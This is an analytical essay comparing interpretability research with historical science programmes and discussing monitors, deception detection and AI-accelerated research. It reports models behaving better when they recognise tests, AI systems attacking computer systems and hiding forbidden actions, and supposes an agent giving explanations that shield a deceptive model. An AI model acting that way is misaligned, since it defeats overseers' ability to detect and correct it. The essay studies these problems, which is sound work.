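Anthropic now publishes dated safety goals, and its recent ones are more specific. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has included targets of 1 October 2026 for upholding Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and 1 January 2027 for fully automated investigations of attacks. Anthropic also records changes to these goals. In July 2026 it declared a policy goal fulfilled and reworded its promise about when it would update the public version of the constitution. It has said it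 doubts isolated computer networks, the subject of another goal, will be feasible in the next one to two years.

The interpretability target would be much harder for outsiders to check than whether a company has updated a document, because Amodei did not say which problems count or how often a method must be right to be reliable. To know whether a method finds most of a model's problems, someone would also need a list of the problems the model actually has, which researchers have only when they plant the faults themselves.

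## Whether interpretability resembles the cancer programme or Apollo

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used the War on Cancer as a warning. Alignment research, which many people consider to include interpretability, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In an online discussion, someone asked why people who worried about AI seldom lobbied for public research money. Wentworth replied that he would prefer no funding to government funding. Another participant asked how $100 billion a year could possibly leave the field worse off.

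Wentworth began with the low success rate of cancer drugs in clinical trials. He thought that if cancer funding fell tenfold, the rate might rise to that of drugs for other diseases, and patients might lose very little. He worried more about a field's standards. In his view, average researchers decide which work gets attention, so if most of them do useless work, they come to judge research in ways that make useless work look good. Newcomers learn from them, and officials who seek expert advice usually ask the wrong expert. He expected that if alignment suddenly received a lot of money, more than 90% of its projects would be useless. Cancer research had made steady progress anyway because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works, but alignment researchers have no comparable test.

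Several people disagreed. One pointed out that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it could hardly have too much money. Another said that machine learning is huge and gets a lot of public money but still makes good progress, perhaps because experiments quickly show what works and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. This person thought interpretability had decent feedback too. Wentworth answered that researchers get good feedback on the dangers they can already foresee, which need research least. Someone else cited French mathematicians, who have secure public jobs and almost as many Fields Medals as the Americans. But mathematicians can check a proof, while the mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

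The cancer programme's history supports Wentworth's argument about standards more than the one about the tenfold cut. Norton Zinder's committee found that contractors reviewed each other's contracts and renewed them almost automatically. But low success rates in trials are weak evidence of waste, since companies try one drug against many kinds of tumour. The criticised virus contracts also helped pay for the discovery of a cancer gene in healthy birds, and nobody could have known beforehand which contracts to keep.

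The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, wants a public programme for interpretability. Its memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government make interpretability a priority in its national AI research plan, sign research agreements with companies, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. FAS contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for reliable interpretability with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. It also acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is difficult at present, and that standard measures might be premature. Agencies that started buying now would have trouble telling good work from bad, as Wentworth feared.

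### The Moon before calculus

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, have compared alignment to planning a trip to the Moon in a world that has rockets but no calculus or celestial mechanics. By this analogy, the most useful safety work would be mathematics, because nobody in that world could aim a rocket at the Moon, however well it was built. The comparison closely resembles the remark about Newton attributed to Sol Spiegelman, which was about cancer rather than AI.

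One critic replied that this was like tenth-century Chinese philosophers doing safety research for the Saturn V with what they knew about fire arrows. A defender thought it was more like Chinese mathematicians working on calculus and gravity, which would have been hard but much easier than designing a rocket's safety features centuries in advance.

Soares and Yudkowsky were mainly defending mathematical theory, but their comparison leaves room for interpretability. To work out gravity, Newton used both mathematics and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler had found in Tycho Brahe's long record of observations. Interpretability researchers may be at Brahe's stage, collecting careful measurements that somebody will later explain.

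In 2023 Soares described interpretability as an important foundation stone for a future science of artificial minds, but he was pessimistic about using that science in time. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives these reasons:

- Researchers who untangle how a model works will also see how to make it more capable, probably before they see how to make it safe.
- Without a mature science, officials can't tell a real solution from a fake one.
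- A theory of AI minds has to work the first time a system has a real chance to seize power. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, but anyone who used it to send a payload close to the speed of light would miss.

One reader objected that the history of flight supports the opposite conclusion. The Wright brothers improved one glider after another, found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, and made their own measurements. They solved control after their gliders had become good enough to practise on. This supports studying real AI models instead of waiting for a theory, though an AI failure could endanger more people than a glider crash, which endangered only the pilot.

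Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks people in AI safety overemphasize the idea that their science is immature and have learned too little from complex engineering projects such as Apollo. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, who described early sciences in which researchers share no framework. Kwa sees little evidence for Kuhn's account beyond Kuhn's own examples. He also notes that people in AI safety want a particular product, a superintelligent AI that is good for humanity. They mostly agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, whereas scientists without a shared framework may not even agree on what counts as an explanation.

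Kwa makes an exception for interpretability, which he thinks fits Kuhn's account better than other parts of alignment do. He also expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with most of the work coming after people understand the general picture but not the exact mechanisms. That is a fair description of cancer research since the 1980s, so his argument for the Apollo comparison is weakest for interpretability.

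### Ngo and Shah on knowing in advance

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability on 1 December 2025. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised it, citing Newton and Darwin. Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended modest, incremental work in a comment. He thinks such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

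Continuing their argument in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Ngo distinguished engineering from science. He defined engineering as changing models until they behave better, and science as work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, let people know in advance that a system was safe. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at science while pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering, and he feared the pragmatic kind would drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company bosses.

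Shah thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they had succeeded. Ngo agreed that engineering might work, but called this "getting lucky" and said it could also do harm. Shah answered that any group in AI safety, including the scientists, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse. Another commenter added that open-ended curiosity had produced powerful AI.

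Ngo asks for settled science, which Apollo's planners mostly had. Shah is willing to proceed without it, as the leukaemia doctors did when they tried combinations of drugs and kept the better ones. But a failed combination harmed only the patients in the trial, and the doctors could see that it had failed. The safety of Shah's approach depends largely on whether AI failures will also be limited and visible.

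### The four questions in 2026

The answers to the questions about theory, a working core, agreed measures and feedback depend on the goal. The ambitious goal is to understand an advanced model well enough to detect deception reliably, including kinds nobody has seen before. The modest goals are to watch models for known warning signs, audit them before release, and find out why a particular incident happened.

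Interpretability, like cancer research, lacks a predictive theory. Researchers can use the emerging theory of how networks learn to forecast some broad features of training, but nobody can calculate whether a probe that works on today's model will work on the next one. Google DeepMind's failed prediction about sparse autoencoder probes is a small example of this difficulty.

Researchers have a working core for the modest goals. It includes probes, steering vectors and the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in a text gives researchers a simple way to translate activations from the middle of a model into readable words, but some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved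 version that groups similar activations, makes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also borrows a fix from another team's version. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. They present this as an informal result, but it is the kind of steady improvement that Richard Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz expected where a crude tool already exists. The ambitious goal has much less to build on, mainly explanations of small circuits.

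People can at least score a monitor by how many bad cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 100 of a million sessions with a model involve sabotage, and a monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 99 real cases and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. Engineers can agree that this is too many false alarms and work on reducing them. But they can count the errors only if somebody knows which sessions were bad, and when the deception is subtle, perhaps nobody does.

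Researchers have no agreed measure for full understanding of a model. Soares suggests testing whether they can write by hand a program that does part of what the model learned to do, and whether they can predict the model's strange failures before seeing them. These are good tests because a vague explanation would fail both, but the field has not adopted them as a standard.

Researchers often get feedback on individual experiments within hours or days, but they get almost none on the ambitious goal. They want to know how a model will behave when it could really escape human control, and they can't safely run that experiment. Soares compares testing a model that can't escape to making a man the mock dictator of a town, where the residents can still throw him out, to learn what he would do with an army.

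| | Full understanding and reliable detection of deception | Monitoring, auditing and investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive theory? | No | No |
| Working core? | Barely: explanations of small circuits | Yes: probes, steering vectors and similar tools |
| Agreed measure of success? | No | Partly: catches and false alarms on known cases |
| Fast feedback? | For experiments, but not for the goal itself | Mostly, except for rare or well-hidden faults |

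The second column looks a lot like the treatment of childhood leukaemia in 1971, when doctors had crude tools that worked and fairly quick results, but no theory. The first column is closer to the plan for a cancer vaccine.

### Cancer in 1971

The Virus Cancer Program could produce its vaccine only if a human leukaemia virus existed. Similarly, ambitious interpretability can succeed only if a network has an explanation short enough for people to follow. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspect that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for most of interpretability's successes so far, and also "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that affects performance. If a model's deception depended on the messy part, researchers could explain most of the network and still miss the deception.

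Both fields have also had to test on substitutes for the real problem. The NCI screened chemicals on mouse tumours without knowing whether the results would hold in people. Interpretability researchers test their methods on faults they have planted, which can be too easy to find. Google DeepMind notes that in Anthropic's hidden-flaw experiment the teams could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

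One sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, commented under Google DeepMind's post that the disappointing results had been "entirely foreseeable". The omission deserves more weight than a judgement made afterwards because it came four years before the results, but it is only one forecast, and people who bet on interpretability in 2021 can point to real discoveries.

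Opinion could still swing back. In a recent essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neural networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought, according to Newsroom America's summary of an October 2026 report on the essay. The essay drew both praise and scepticism. If Cammarata is right, the vaccine comparison is too pessimistic, because the explanation that ambitious researchers are looking for exists.

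### Apollo and the F-1

Anyone who wants to run monitoring as an engineering project can cite the F-1 rocket engine. Its designers knew the basic laws but needed repeated testing to make it burn steadily. Interpretability researchers also know the basic rules of a network but can't predict its behaviour from them. The F-1 engineers used explosive charges to provoke instability, and auditors can similarly plant a fault in a model or steer it to treat a test as real.

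Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, whereas the performance of Apollo's F-1 rocket engine didn't depend on whether engineers were watching. Once the F-1 had passed its tests, NASA could also keep using the same design, but a monitor may need new tests for every model.

In 1961, George Low's group could say that Apollo needed no breakthrough. Someone planning interpretability research today could honestly say something similar about building a monitor for a known warning sign, but not about reliably detecting every kind of deception.

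### Gene therapy in 1995

Gene therapists in the mid-1990s had a worthwhile goal and plenty of money, but they rushed into trials before they had a reliable vector. Interpretability researchers similarly rushed into sparse autoencoders before they had good evidence that these were the right tool for most jobs.

The NIH's review panel still wanted trials in patients, because mice could mislead researchers. Google DeepMind's team gives similar advice. It thinks very small language models, and models with deliberately planted faults, are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't matter elsewhere, so it asks for a stronger justification before anyone starts a project on them.

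A commenter disagreed, arguing that future models may differ from today's more than an artificial model does. One current trick is to write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model finish the sentence. This can reveal things the model would otherwise hide, but a cleverer model might notice the trick and stop cooperating. The commenter suggested teaching a current model about the trick and then testing which methods still work.

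Gene therapy is the most useful of these comparisons for deciding what to do next, because it shows that a bad tool does not imply a bad goal. But it is too hopeful as a forecast. Gene therapists knew from the start which gene was missing in many diseases, and they still needed about 27 years to produce approved treatments. Nobody yet knows what would correspond to the missing gene in a deceptive model.

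### Conditions that none of the earlier missions had

An interpretability researcher can copy a model exactly, run it a thousand times on the same sentence and change one number each time, whereas an oncologist can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher can also inspect every part of the model, and many experiments cost very little. Companies keep their most advanced models to themselves, but anyone can download and study others. These advantages are the best reason to expect interpretability to move faster than cancer research did.

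On the other hand, the object of study keeps changing. A human cell in 2026 works the same way as one in 1976, so the discovery of *src* is still true and useful. AI models change every few months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading that reasoning has been one of the simplest ways to find out what a model is doing, and it is becoming less dependable as models improve. Future models might even reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but knows too little about what they will look like to study it productively. Still, some findings,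 such as superposition, have remained relevant for years and across several model designs.

Interpretability may also make the problem worse, whereas nothing biologists learned about oncogenes made tumours more dangerous. If Soares is right, a detailed account of how a model works would help companies build more powerful models, so people would need the safety benefits sooner.

Interpretability researchers do not control their deadline, whereas Kennedy chose Apollo's and could have moved it. Cancer researchers missed the campaigners' target of 1976, but their work still helped patients decades later. A method for detecting deception might be much less useful if it arrived after a deceptive system had done irreversible harm.

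The pressure is changing what researchers do. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from its long-term effort to understand networks fully to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for bad intentions they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it still does some basic science. The change matters more than most teams' changes of plan because Anthropic was the best-known home of the ambitious programme. Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking".

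Those incidents are the closest thing AI safety has to a death rate, but they are a poor substitute. John Bailar could embarrass the NCI in 1986 because officials recorded nearly every cancer death. People can record a model's deception only if they notice it, so if reported incidents rise, models may be getting worse or monitors may be getting better.

A method ecologists use to count fish they can't see might help a little in estimating how many incidents monitors miss. Suppose one monitor finds 40 real incidents, another finds 30, and 12 of these are found by both. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the incidents, there were about 100 in total (30/0.3), of which the two monitors together missed about 42. But this assumes that the monitors miss incidents independently. A model that hid its reasoning well would probably evade both, and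 the estimate would then be too low.

### AI that speeds up research

Interpretability researchers can use AI assistants that improve every few months, which none of the earlier missions had. If AI can now do much of the research, a comparison based on how long human scientists took may be out of date.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to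 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

The restriction to well-defined tasks matters a lot for interpretability, but it is easy to overlook. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

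AI agents help more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the company still describes humans as central to AI development.

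AI agents can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, measured the result and tried again. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not help. A team with several months might have beaten the agents.

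These agents could check their success against public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such problems, and contrast them with work that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite an argument that automating such work could be dangerous because people might not notice the agent's mistakes. Within interpretability, the agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* were much better at finding features that detect a concept than features that control it.

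AI will probably speed up monitoring more than full understanding. It may speed up the building of more capable AI most of all, because companies can measure capability well. Kwa has argued that faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount, though others at METR disagree with his model. Much of the work in interpretability is deciding what results mean. If that takes half of a project's time and coding takes the other half, even instant coding can only double the pace.

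Faster research alone would not solve the deadline problem either. Suppose that, at the old pace, researchers needed six years to learn to detect deception and companies needed three years to build a system dangerous enough to require it. If AI doubles the pace of both, the safety research takes three years and the dangerous system takes one and a half, so the research is still too late. To finish at the same time, safety research would have to speed up twice as much as development, to four times its old pace.

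The time available may also be shrinking quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's evidence similarly and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. A forecast that depends on a trend continuing for another year deserves some caution, but it would be reckless to plan on having the 27 years that gene therapy took.

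AI might help most if it could produce explanations that people can test. A researcher can test an agent's explanation of a circuit without trusting the agent, by using the explanation to predict what the model will do after a specific change, then making the change and checking the prediction. This catches many mistakes, but only in the situations somebody thinks to try. An agent protecting a deceptive model could offer an explanation that is accurate except in situations researchers are unlikely to test.
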